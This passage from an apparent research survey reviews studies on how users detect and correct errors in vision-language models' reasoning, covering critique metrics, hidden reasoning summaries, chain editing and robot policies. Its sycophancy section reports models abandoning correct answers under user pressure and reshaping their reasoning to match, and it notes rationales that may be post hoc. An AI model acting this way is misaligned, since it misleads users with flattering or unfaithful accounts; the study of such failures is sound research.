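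Models asked to find errors have the same difficulty as people. Park and colleagues gave their altered chains to six vision-language models, which caught 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions but only 30 to 68 percent of the missing steps. A prompt written to look for omissions found 90 percent of them but raised a false alarm on half of the clean chains, so a user who relied on it would spend much of their time checking sound reasoning.

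### How the reasons are laid out

Malaviya and colleagues' text-only study examined whether some rationale formats make errors easier to find and correct. A model wrote a rationale from a passage, and a second step answered the question using the rationale without the passage. The answer therefore had to depend on the rationale more than it would need to if an image were also available. Participants saw wrong answers with rationales in five formats. For each wrong answer, they identified the faulty step, described the error and suggested a fix without revealing the right answer. The model then revised the rationale using this feedback and answered again.

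| Format | What the reader sees | Right after feedback: general passages | Right after feedback: medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked-up quotations | Sentences from the passage, with pronouns explained in brackets | 29.7% | 15.0% |
| Annotated report | Quotations, each followed by an inference | 38.3% | 20.4% |
| Procedure | A plan made of fixed operations | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| Subquestions | The question broken into smaller ones | 36.5% | 14.3% |
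| Decision tree | Yes/no questions, including the branches not taken | 37.5% | 17.1% |

Participants found marked-up quotations the easiest format to comment on, perhaps because it is simple to say that a quotation lacks something. But on the general passages, comments on this format repaired the fewest answers. Quotations alone don't show the inferences drawn from them, so a user can't point to the step where the reasoning went wrong. The procedure's fixed operations did well on general passages and worst on medical ones, where no operation covers an objection such as a missing control group.

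Participants already knew the right answer, so the results apply only to people who know that something is wrong. The researchers also did not score whether participants had named the right step. Finding the error was often not enough to correct the answer. Depending on format and dataset, the model incorporated the comment into its rationale in about half to 71 percent of cases, and many of those revisions still led to a wrong answer.

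Quotations do help with the earlier task of deciding whether an answer is right. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) gave people a passage, a question and an answer that was wrong half the time. Without a rationale, people took a median of 322 seconds per set of five questions. Highlighting the sentence that the system relied on saved about 21 seconds, and explaining its pronouns as well saved about 36. Both versions also made people more accurate. Highlighting shows readers where to look in a source they can check, which a fluent paragraph about a photograph does not. The nearest equivalent for an image would be to mark the region that each statement describes, but neither of these text-only studies shows how well that would work.

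### What commercial products show

Readers in these experiments saw the whole rationale, but users of commercial models often see a summary of the reasoning chain instead. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveys seven providers as of March 2026, based on the companies' documentation. The apps of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full chain. Developers using a programming interface got summaries from OpenAI and Google, no reasoning from xAI, and the full chain from the other four.

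Anthropic's documentation contradicts the entry for its Claude models. The *extended thinking* page says that developers receive a summary of the reasoning from Claude 4 models and must contact the company if they need the full text. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, returned the full text. A separate Anthropic page adds that many models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for the summary.

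The model bases its answer on the full chain of reasoning, but the user reads only a summary, and editing the summary does not change the chain. For Claude, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning does not receive it. A user can paste a corrected summary into a new message, but one of the two medical models described earlier followed edits much less often when they came from outside its own reasoning.

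Summaries also make errors harder to trace. If the summary wrongly describes the umbrellas as open, the mistake may be in the chain or the summarising model may have introduced it. If the summary skips a step, the user can't tell whether the model skipped it too. The summary may also omit a false observation that decided the answer. The user can still write a critique saying that the umbrellas are closed, because this requires only the photograph and a statement that contradicts it.

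Showing the full chain would not solve the problem for most readers. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a chain from a text model. Several complained that it was too long, and four could not trace its conclusions back to their premises. The researchers then built a tool that marks suspicious sentences. It caught 80 percent of the wrong sentences on average, but only about 31 percent of the sentences it marked were wrong.

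If a product hides the model's chain of thought, the user can ask the model to write out its reasons in the visible reply before it answers. The user can read these reasons in full and comment on them, and they are short enough to check against the image. But the model may have already settled on its answer in the hidden reasoning, which would make the visible reasons in effect a post-hoc rationale, even though they appear before the answer.

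## Telling the model what is wrong and letting it answer again

A user who finds a mistake can describe it in a critique and ask the model to answer again. The model then generates a new rationale z′ and answer y′ from p(z′, y′ | x, z, y, c), where x is the image and question, z and y are the first rationale and answer, and c is the critique.

Critiques differ in how much reasoning they leave to the model. In the drying street example, a user might write "The umbrellas are closed", which corrects an observation and leaves the model to draw the conclusion. "It isn't raining" supplies the conclusion. Even "That's wrong" gives away the answer to a yes/no question. As with edits to a chain, a model that corrects its answer may therefore have copied it from the user.

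### Correction rate and correction gain

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After feedback, it corrects 30 of the 40 wrong answers but changes 3 of the 60 right answers to wrong ones. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, which is 30 of 40, or 75 percent. The correction gain is the correction rate minus the share of initially right answers that become wrong (3 of 60, or 5 percent), which is 70 percentage points. Accuracy rises from 60 to 87 percent, because the model keeps 57 right answers and adds 30.

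Without the subtraction, a model could score well by changing its answer whenever anyone comments on it. On yes/no questions, such a model would have a correction rate of 100 percent but a gain of zero.

A gain of 70 can still lower accuracy if the model was already right most of the time. If a is the initial accuracy, r the correction rate and s the share of right answers that become wrong, the new accuracy is a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r. The higher a is, the more the result depends on s. With the same r and s, a model that starts at 95 percent ends at 94, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that can become wrong.

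### Critiques by people and critiques by models

*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measured both how often models corrected wrong answers and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. It used 1,645 answers from seven models to questions from 18 datasets, covering mathematics, science, counting, spatial relations and text in photographs. Each answer included a reasoning chain of at most five sentences. Three computer science students judged all 5,604 steps and explained what was wrong with each faulty one. The final answer was wrong in 502 cases. Another 179 answers, about one in six of the 1,143 right ones, contained a reasoning error.

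The researchers then tested 24 models as critics of these chains and as correctors. A corrector received the image, the question, the chain and a critique, and answered the question again. The table gives the correction gain for four models with critiques from different sources. The LookBack procedure, described below, makes the model check the image before it writes a critique.

| Model | Its own critique | Its own critique, with LookBack | Human critique |
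|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 5.4 | 11.7 | 52.7 |
| InternVL2-26B | 6.0 | 14.4 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.9 | 36.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 28.8 | 34.9 | 76.2 |

GPT-4o gained 76.2 with human critiques and 28.8 with its own. Because 76.2 is a gain, the share of errors that GPT-4o corrected was at least that high, although the paper's summary describes it as up to 76 percent. Other models gained less from the same human critiques. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL gained 31.5, less than the 50.8 of the 7-billion-parameter version, and DeepSeek-VL gained only 2.3. With its own critiques, DeepSeek-VL's gain was −17.9.

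The human critiques probably revealed the right answer fairly often, though Wu and colleagues do not count these cases. Each critique included a verdict on the final answer. Some questions, such as whether there is a person in the image, have only two possible answers, so a verdict of "incorrect" reveals the right one. A verdict of "correct" also gives the model a reason to keep its answer, so it changes fewer right answers to wrong ones. The explanations can reveal the answer too. An annotator can hardly explain a mistake about the colour of a door, for example, without naming the right colour.

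The verdict alone does not explain the whole effect. When the researchers added step-by-step judgements and explanations to the human critiques, the gain rose consistently. Detailed critiques by models did not help reliably and sometimes made the results worse. The researchers did not separate explanations that name the answer from those that only correct an observation, so the results can't show how much the models reasoned from the comments.

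It also scored only the new answer and did not check whether the new rationale was any better, so a model could leave all 179 process errors in place without lowering its score. The result is therefore encouraging, but only indirect evidence that users can correct the explanation itself.

### What models miss as critics

The gap between the columns comes from the quality of the critiques. Wu and colleagues scored critics on whether they spotted wrong answers, spotted wrong steps and explained the errors correctly, then combined the three scores into one. GPT-4o scored 52.4 out of 100, while a trained annotator who had the right answers scored 86.5.

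Models had particular trouble criticising the parts of a reasoning chain that described the image. GPT-4o scored 46.8 on perception tasks and 55.7 on reasoning tasks, while the human annotator did slightly better on perception than on reasoning. Even in the reasoning tasks, misreading the image caused or contributed to 60 percent of the faulty critiques that the researchers examined. A model that has misread the umbrellas as open is likely to misread them again when it checks its own work.

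Models also tended not to mark inputs as incorrect, and one version of LLaVA-1.6 did so for only 5.7 percent of them. When models did find an error, they tended to reject the steps after it as well, including steps that did not depend on it. One model rejected the fifth step of a chain because of a mistake in the fourth, although the fifth relied on the third.

LookBack addresses the problem with perception. Much as in the visual fidelity check described earlier, the model turns the claims in each step into questions and answers them from the image. It then uses the answers to write its critique. LookBack raised the critique scores of all four models tested, and most improved more on perception than on reasoning. However, the resulting critiques improved correction less than half as much as human critiques did.

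A later benchmark, *MM-CRITIC* (2025), found that models wrote their worst critiques for responses of middling quality and judged good responses more easily. A person's comment may help most with middling responses, because a rationale with one wrong observation among several right ones would often be of middling quality.

### Feedback that holds back the answer

Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *InterFeedback*, tried to keep the feedback from giving the answer away. One trained user worked through 120 tasks with each of four commercial models. Eighty tasks were visual logic puzzles (such as choosing the next shape in a sequence), 20 came from datasets of questions about images, and 20 were text-only problems in mathematics and coding. When a model was wrong, the user gave a simple hint, then a longer explanation if the model failed again, and finally the correct answer.

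According to the paper's abstract, even OpenAI's o1 had trouble using human feedback and scored below 50 percent on average. But the averages, which range from 32.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 48.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are the shares of tasks that the models solved before they received any feedback. The paper's text confirms this for GPT-4o, which solved 38.3 percent of the tasks in "round 0", the same number as its average.

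A separate table lists each round's correction rate as a share of all the initial errors. For every model, the three rates add up to about 100 percent, as expected if the last round supplies the answer. The percentages convert to the following numbers of tasks.

| Model | Right before feedback | Repaired after the hint | Repaired after the explanation | Right in all, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
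| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 23 | 19 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 31 | 19 | 96 |
| OpenAI o1 | 56 | 25 | 12 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 39 | 30 | 16 | 85 |

Without being given the answer, the models therefore repaired between 57 and 68 percent of their errors, and accuracy rose to between 71 and 83 percent. These figures look much better than the headline result, but guessing could produce similar repair rates. Most of the questions had four options, so a model that ignored the content of the feedback, ruled out each rejected answer and guessed among the rest would repair a third of its errors after one round and two thirds after two. The models repaired 37 to 42 percent after one round, and after two rounds none did clearly better than blind elimination.

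Zhao and colleagues saw signs of such guessing. They gave o1 the same puzzle twice, with the same feedback each time. The correct answer was B. In one run o1 answered D, then C, then B, and in the other it answered A, C, D and then B. A model that understood the feedback would be unlikely to try every option. One puzzle can't show how common this is, and models could also score near the guessing rate if they understood some of the feedback on easy items and none on hard ones. Even so, the correction rates aren't evidence that the models understood the feedback.

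A second experiment compared feedback that included an explanation with a bare statement that the answer was wrong. It tested ten small open models, with a stronger model simulating the user. On mathematics problems with diagrams, explanations by GPT-4o raised LLaVA-OneVision's correction rate from 18.0 to 36.2 percent and InternVL2-8B's from 41.2 to 49.6 percent, but lowered Qwen2-VL's from 72.2 to 66.8 percent. When the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the feedback, several models did better with the bare statement than with its explanations, so a bad explanation can evidently do more harm than none.

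This second experiment used only questions that the model had got wrong and the simulated user had got right, so it measured correction rates but could not measure gains. A model that drops any answer on request would do well in it.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Apart from the headline figure, the best models in one study gained about 76, while the correction rate in the other was 57 to 68 percent. The conditions were different enough to explain this gap. Wu and colleagues' annotators commented on every wrong step, said whether the answer was right, and could reveal the correct one. In the other study, the user had to withhold the answer for two rounds, and most of the tasks were abstract puzzles chosen for their difficulty.

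The two studies also differed in whose errors the model revised. In the study with human critiques, GPT-4o mostly revised chains by other models, some of them much weaker, and could presumably have answered many of those questions correctly by itself. In the study with the trained user, each model revised its own errors, so it had just failed every question it was asked to answer again. When a person corrects an assistant, the assistant is nearly always revising its own errors too.

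Both studies tested models from 2023 to early 2025 that newer ones have long since replaced, so their percentages are out of date. But they still show that a correction rate means little unless it is reported with the number of answer options, the wording of the feedback, and what happened to the answers that were initially right.

Newer results on text agree. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in a language model's responses and had simulated users comment on them. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the error in 81.7 percent of cases with no comment, 84.9 percent when the comment said only that the response was wrong, and 90.9 percent when it named the problem without giving the solution. Naming the problem helped about three times as much as saying only that the response was wrong, though this recent model needed either kind of comment far less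 than the older models did.

Some of the difficulty may lie in how models are trained. *Feedback Friction* (2025) finds that language models do not fully incorporate good feedback, and rules out the models' confidence, the familiarity of the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations. It does not identify the cause, but suggests further training as the most promising remedy. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports some success with such training. The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations in which a teacher helps with mathematics problems, then tested it with a teacher model on other tasks. Its score rose from 42 to 56 on language puzzles and from 33.3 to 37.0 on programming problems. Training on the same kind of material without the conversations barely improved either score.

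### The old answer stays in the conversation

When a user critiques an answer, the mistake is still in the conversation. The model reads its own earlier statement that the umbrellas are open, then the user's objection, and must give an answer consistent with the photograph. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) used videos to study how much this kind of earlier text matters, testing 18 models that included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3.

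Each conversation began with 24 frames from a video and a vague question, such as which object the user was thinking of. Each later message added one true clue, and the model could reply after each one. Average accuracy was 39.3 percent, compared with 50.0 percent when all the clues came in a single message. The frames were available throughout, so the models had lost no information.

The models' own earlier replies were part of the cause. When the researchers deleted those replies before the final answer, accuracy rose in all six models they tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. When they replaced the replies with a consistent wrong guess, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by 28.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. An experiment with greyed-out frames suggests that a model's final answer depends less on the video when its old answers are still in the conversation. When everything came in one message, hiding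 the frames that held the evidence lowered the accuracy of seven models by an average of 15.0 points more than hiding an equal number of other frames. The difference was only 5.7 points in the conversation, and 13.7 points when the old replies were deleted.

A smaller test on 150 questions compared kinds of leftover text. Vague reasoning that named no answer did no measurable harm compared with the neutral reply "Noted." An explicit wrong answer lowered accuracy by 6 to 25 points, depending on the model. A false description of the scene that gave no answer sharply lowered one model's accuracy but did not lower that of the other two. For most of these models, then, the old conclusion did more harm than the old reasons, so criticising the reasons while leaving the conclusion alone may not repair an answer.

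Suresh and colleagues also compared deletion with explicit correction by a user who knew which guesses were wrong. The two worked about equally well on three models, but deletion worked much better on a fourth. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 58.0 to 54.7 percent when it was only told to ignore its earlier answers.

This result may not carry over completely to finished rationales that a user has criticised, because these replies were guesses made before the model had all the clues. It does suggest an easy alternative to arguing with the first answer. The user can open a new conversation with the same photograph and write "The umbrellas are closed. Is it raining?" This puts a correct human reason in the prompt from the start and keeps the model's earlier mistake out of the conversation.

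### When the user is wrong

So far, the person giving feedback has been right and the model wrong. Real users also object to right answers, because they have misread the picture or know less about the subject than they think. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes a right answer to please the user, and each such change reduces the correction gain. The 3 spoiled answers in the example at the start would result if the user wrongly challenged 6 of the 60 right answers and the model changed half of them.

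Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, tested whether models give in to users more often when the evidence is an image. They asked several models yes/no questions and then applied mild pressure, for example "I don't think that's right. Please answer again." They repeated the test with a written description in place of the image. GPT-4o changed its answer in 12.4 percent of cases with images and 7.5 percent with descriptions. For InternVL2-8B, the figures were 19.4 and 13.5 percent. Lowering the resolution of the images led to more changes. The researchers conclude that models are less confident about images than about text, so a user's opinion influences their answers more when the evidence is an image.

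In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results when they tested five models on clock faces, pathology images, mathematics with figures and questions about stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly, then had a simulated user assert a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, averaged over five ways of phrasing the claim.

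| Model | Claim made along with the question | Claim made after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |

The right-hand column covers the case where a user comments on an answer. Two of the five models gave up a right answer more than half the time. These rates are much higher than those Pi and colleagues reported, but that doesn't mean newer models are more compliant. The earlier test used simple questions and hesitant users, while this one used harder questions and often flat contradiction.

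The most effective way to mislead the models was simply to state the wrong answer, which worked better than claiming expertise, citing what other people thought or expressing great confidence. When this statement came with the question, it succeeded 57.9 percent of the time on average. People tend to type similarly short, blunt corrections.

The subject mattered as much as the phrasing. Models were most easily swayed on the pathology images, where the questions had yes/no answers and the user asserted the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning gave way to the user in 95.7 percent of cases there when the user made the claim after the model had answered. All the models resisted the user's claims best on the questions about stereotypes.

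The new rationale gives a mistaken user little warning, because it usually supports the mistake. Islam and colleagues found that the model's reasoning and answer almost always changed together to agree with the user. In some cases the model reported seeing something different in the image from what it had reported before. A model can also acknowledge the user's influence and still give the wrong answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL pictures of coloured polygons with misleading marks, and it chose the suggested wrong answer in 88 percent of cases, usually without mentioning the marks. When they added a misleading hint in words, the model mentioned the cues far more often, but its error rate rose to 98 percent.

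Islam and colleagues tested whether the altered reasoning was causing the wrong answers. They took cases in which a model had given in to the user's claim under all five phrasings, replaced its reasoning with the correct chain it had written before the user interfered, and had it answer again with the claim still in place. The model returned to the right answer in 79.2 percent of the mathematics cases but only 31.4 percent of the pathology cases. Good reasoning in the input can outweigh the user's claim when the answer takes several steps to work out, but the model mostly follows the user when the answer depends on a single judgement about an image.

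### Checking an objection before accepting it

To stop models from accepting false corrections, Pi and colleagues trained one on examples in which the user was misleading and the model kept to the truth. The trained model resisted mistaken users, but it also resisted users who were right, because it had learned to prefer its first answer regardless of the feedback. The training therefore reduced both the losses and the repairs that make up the correction gain.

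Their alternative has the model describe the image and consider whether the user's remark is misleading or corrective before answering. They trained models on 30,000 examples of this procedure and report that it reduced sycophancy without making the models stubborn. The procedure also gives the user a description to check, unlike a bare refusal to change the answer.

The order of these steps can greatly affect accuracy. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired pictures of strange scenes with false sentences describing what one would normally expect. The sentences stood in for captions or retrieved documents rather than a user's objections, but they conflicted with the image in the same way. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9 percent of the questions correctly when it received the image and the sentence together. It answered 84.2 percent correctly when it first described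 the image without seeing the sentence, then weighed its description against the sentence in a separate step.

The other results were less dramatic. When a different model wrote the false sentences, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0 percent without the two-step procedure and 85.0 percent with it. Qwen3-Instruct did worse with the procedure, falling from 77.8 to 68.0 percent on the original sentences. The accompanying text seems to help some models make sense of the picture even when the text is false.

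A procedure like this can also lead the model to keep its own mistakes. Lai and Huang instructed the model to favour its description over the text whenever the description was confident and the two disagreed. If the model confidently describes the umbrellas as open, under this rule it will reject a user's correct statement that they are closed. For agents that act in a simulated world through text, *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes treating a correction as a hypothesis until the agent's observations confirm it, contradict it or prompt a further check. An agent can look again from another position, but a model with a single photograph can only re-examine the same pixels. If it misread them the first time, the user may be the only one who can see the error.

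## Rewriting the rationale and letting the model continue

In a rewrite, the user replaces the faulty part of the model's first attempt with their own text before the model continues, whereas a critique leaves that attempt in the conversation.

Suppose the reasoning chain for the drying street reads: "The street is wet. The umbrellas are open. People are sheltering from the rain. So it is raining." The user stops the model, or waits for it to finish, and changes the second sentence to "The umbrellas are closed." The user then deletes the two sentences after it and has the model continue. If the chain consists of steps z₁ to zₙ and the user replaces step k with the text u, the model draws its new steps and its new answer y′ from

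p(z′ₖ₊₁, …, y′ | x, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁, u),

where x is the image and the question. The wrong step, the steps that built on it and the old answer are all gone from the input.

Two interfaces let users edit the reasoning of text-only models. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) draws the chain of reasoning as a graph. Users can "prune" a step, which also removes every step that depends on it, and "graft" a new step onto one that remains. The program then combines the remaining steps with the user's text and prompts the model to continue from there. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) breaks a long chain into a tree of topics whose parts users can add, edit, delete or regenerate.

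Rewriting a rationale requires more of the user than critiquing it, because a rewrite has to contain the correct observation, while a critique can just tell the model to "look at the umbrellas again."

### A robot that writes before it moves

The first clear demonstration of this on a model that takes images as input came from robotics. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a policy (a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements) to write out its reasoning before it acts. The policy restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current step, names and justifies a simple movement such as "move left", and finally gives the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects in view. Slightly earlier, *RT-H* (2024) let users overwrite a short movement phrase that the robot then carried out, but that phrase was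 not part of a longer chain of reasons.

To test corrections, Zawalski and colleagues returned to the tasks that were hardest for their policy: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up an object that was not yellow. On its own, the policy succeeded 32 percent of the time. When a human operator could interrupt once per episode to comment in ordinary language, for example that the cup was tall or that the screwdriver was in the back right corner, the success rate rose to 80 percent.

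The operator commented on the robot's reasoning chain, and ChatGPT used the comment, the task, the current chain and five worked examples to write a corrected chain in the format the policy expected. In one case, the robot's chain located the cup below the arm and ended with "Move down", and the operator objected that the cup was in front of the gripper. ChatGPT had to change the location and everything that followed from it, including the movement. The robot resumed from the new chain and kept it fixed for five steps. This method spares users from learning the robot's format, but ChatGPT can misunderstand their comments.

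The researchers gave the same help to two policies that do not write out their reasoning: OpenVLA, which has the same underlying model and robot training data as the policy that does, and RT-2-X, which is about seven times larger. Each received one comment per episode. Because these two policies had no reasoning chain to edit, ChatGPT rewrote the task instruction to include the comment. Neither gained as much as the policy with a chain.

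That comparison favours the chain, but differences in training could also explain it. The reasoning policy had seen phrases like "move right" paired with matching movements throughout its training, while the other two had mostly learned instructions that name a whole task, such as putting a carrot on a plate. Those two may have failed to follow a comment about direction in the instruction only because they had never learned to read one there. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that a policy can write one plan and carry out another, although in their experience the two usually agreed.

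### Pointing instead of describing

Some corrections are easier to make by pointing than in words, such as showing which of two identical cups on a table is the right one. *Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian et al., 2026) presents GTA-VLA, a policy that accepts a point, a box or a line drawn on the camera image. The model receives the coordinates together with the instruction, then writes a reasoning chain that splits the task into steps, locates the target and sketches a path for the gripper.

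The user's mark constrains the target-locating step before the model writes it, rather than overwriting it afterward, and the rest of the chain follows from that step. This is a sensible place to intervene, because when the researchers removed the target-locating part of the chain, success on a standard set of tasks fell from 81.2 to 66.7 percent, a larger drop than from removing either of the other parts.

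They then compared marks with a detailed verbal instruction in scenes where the target was hard to identify:

| Guidance given to GTA-VLA | Unfamiliar objects | Similar objects nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed verbal instruction | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| Point | 40.9% | 54.2% |
| Box | 56.9% | 43.7% |

A box helped most when the model did not recognise the object, since it shows the object's whole extent. A point worked better when similar objects were close together, perhaps because a box can include part of a neighbouring object. Drawn paths helped much less, raising success only from 27.8 to 30.5 percent on tasks that required steering around obstacles.

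A program placed the marks in these tests using the simulator's record of where everything was, so the figures describe well-placed marks, not those a hurried user would draw. The advantage of marks over words is still plausible, because the verbal instructions weren't handicapped by a user's haste either.

*MolmoAct* (2025) also argues that steering by words alone gives imprecise control, so it lets users draw the gripper's path on the image as up to five connected points. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) bypasses language. The user's input replaces some of the tokens that encode the movement, and the policy completes the rest. This is the same mechanism as in a rewritten chain, except that the user is correcting a motion rather than a reason.

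### When the robot has already started

Wrong text is easy to delete, but a robot that has acted on it may already be carrying the butter across the table. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with policies that write no reasoning chain. A separate agent, usually Claude Opus 5.5, monitors the robot and has access to the user's request. If the user calls out "the milk, not the butter", the agent rewrites the instruction.

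The new instruction alone was rarely enough when the task changed after the robot had carried out three short sequences of actions. One policy completed the new task in 7 percent of episodes and another in 20 percent. These policies had learned to follow instructions from a normal starting position, not partway through another task. Zhang and colleagues had the robot open its gripper and run its past commands backwards before it acted on the new instruction. This raised success to 91 percent for the first policy and 100 percent for the second, without further training. When only the object changed, the policies fetched the right one in 71 and 47 percent of episodes without the reversal, and in every episode with it.

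The agent could also notice mistakes that the user had not pointed out. In some episodes the robot received the wrong task from the start, as if it had misheard, and only the agent knew the real request. The two policies completed the requested task in 96 and 100 percent of these episodes with the agent, and in none without it. All these tests ran in simulators with prepared requests, so they do not show how well the agent would interpret a real user's half-finished sentence.

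*RoboThink* also supports the suspicion about the 2024 comparison. The researchers added a small constant error to the robot's motor commands and put advice such as "push right, slightly" into the instruction. With errors drawn at random for each episode, success fell from 42 percent without the advice to 16 percent with it. The policy reacted to the presence of the advice but moved the same way when the advice was reversed. Success reached 84 percent after the researchers trained the part of the policy that produces movements to read such advice through a separate input. Whether a correction works thus depends heavily on the model having learned to use that kind of text in that position.

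### Editing compared with criticising

*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on questions about images. In one condition, the user described the error in a follow-up message. In the other, the user edited the reasoning chain like a document with tracked changes, and the program sent the edited chain back with the original question in a fresh session. The table gives the share of questions that the main model, Qwen-VL-Max, solved before and after one round of correction.

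| Questions | Before correction | After one critique | After one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 89.1% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Gaokao-MM (Chinese university entrance exam) | 68.0% | 80.8% | 87.0% |
| STEM20K (harder science and mathematics) | 54.2% | 65.2% | 74.9% |

These results mean that critiques corrected 48, 40 and 24 percent of the initial failures in the three sets, and edits corrected 73, 59 and 45 percent. A question counted as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were fully correct.

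The difference was smaller for other models. After one round, editing was ahead by about 4 points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 and by 6.5 for Gemini 2.0. The difference also narrowed with more rounds. On the entrance exam questions, Qwen-VL-Max reached 88.9 percent after four critiques and 93.4 percent after four edits. In a separate comparison, the tree-based editor from *Interactive Reasoning* did almost as well as the new method, reaching 96.1 percent after five rounds, while the new method reached 96.8.

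Most of the corrections came from a simulated user, a program with access to the reference solutions, and a language model judged most of the results. On 200 difficult problems that the model had initially failed, it solved 172 within four rounds when students from leading universities made the corrections and 150 when the program did, so the program does not seem to have been an unusually skilful editor. But it could use the reference solutions to identify which step to change. Some expert users also worked out parts of the calculation themselves, which raised the first-round result on the hardest set to 82.4 percent, although they were then doing some of the model's work.

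The study corrected only failed responses, so it gives no figure for correction gain. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that if the user's edit is wrong, the model may follow it and make up reasons to support it. Unlike a rewrite, a critique leaves the model's own observation in the input alongside the user's, so both can influence the answer.

The method puts the edited chain in the user's message instead of replacing the model's own output, which can weaken the edit's effect. However, it works with commercial models that do not let users write into the response.

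### When the text is the only evidence

In all these systems the model still has the image, and it can ignore the edited text in favour of what it sees. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, removed that possibility. A vision-language model writes several captions for an image, and a program deletes any class names from them. A separate text classifier then names the class from the captions alone. It never receives the pixels, so every prediction has to come from words that a user can read and change. (In a concept bottleneck model, the user would change a numerical score instead.)

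To test the effect of editing captions, the researchers took the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong in each of three datasets. They added to each caption one phrase describing a feature typical of the image's true class, then ran the same classifier again.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | 60.6% | 72.8% | 12.2 |
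| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals) | 62.3% | 75.2% | 13.0 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 41.7% | 55.5% | 13.8 |

No humans took part in what Cagliyan and colleagues call human intervention. A program looked up the true class of each image and took the top phrase from that class's list. A user who already knew the class would not need to edit the caption, because they could correct the label directly.

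The choice of phrase was also favourable because the researchers had ranked the phrases by how much erasing them from training captions lowered the classifier's score for the right class. The added phrase was therefore the one most likely to sway this classifier. The procedure did not include a check that the feature was visible in the photograph, so some edits may have been false descriptions that happened to produce the right label. A phrase typical of a wrong class might well have pushed the classifier the other way, but the researchers did not report that test.

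The experiment shows that changing the text changes the prediction. But after a strong hint towards the right species, the classifier still got 44.5 percent of the bird photographs wrong, perhaps because the rest of each caption still described another bird.

Real users might not find such edits. Someone who knows nothing about birds could compare a caption with the photograph and add "white stripe above the eye", but they might just as easily add the colour of the branch. A fair test would show people the image and the captions but not the class, let them change what they liked, and count how often the prediction improved. The same objection applies to the simulated user with reference solutions and to the marks taken from a simulator. It applies less to the 2024 robot experiment, where a person had to work out what was going wrong by watching the scene and could see a screwdriver in the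 corner without needing a hidden label.

Passing everything through text also loses information, because a caption inevitably leaves out some of what the image contains. On the full set of bird photographs, the caption-based classifier reached 76.9 percent, while the best image-based concept model in the comparison reached 86.7 percent. The two models differ in more than the caption, so it may not explain the whole gap.

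### What a rewrite cannot repair

A rewrite can supply a missing observation, but it doesn't make the model better at reading the image. Zhou and colleagues found that both critiques and edits had limited success when the model's original error was to misread or overlook something in the image. A user who writes "The umbrellas are closed" corrects only that fact. If the next step depends on whether the people are walking or waiting, the model has to go back to an image it has already misread. If it makes enough of these errors, the user ends up having to describe the whole picture.

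Steps after the edit cause trouble as well. Zhou and colleagues observed that a faulty chain often starts well, goes wrong in the middle and carries the error through to the end. Users tend to fix the middle and leave the ending half-changed, so the chain then contradicts itself. Deleting the ending doesn't always help, because the model may generate the same wrong steps again from a beginning that looks much like the old one. The researchers' program therefore does more than delete:

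- It marks the user's edit in bold.
- It strips filler phrases from the steps before the edit.
- It removes the steps after the edit, keeping only their headings.
- It masks numbers outside the edit, so that the model does not fall back on its earlier calculation.

Another model then rephrases the result. The method's correction score dropped by 23.3 percent without the processing in this list, and by 17.6 percent without the rephrasing. A user who edits by hand could imitate part of this by also rewording the text before the correction.

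Robots face a similar problem over time. In the experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, the policy kept the corrected chain for five steps, and the operator could intervene only once. If the policy makes the same perceptual error when it next processes the scene, its new chain can undo the correction.

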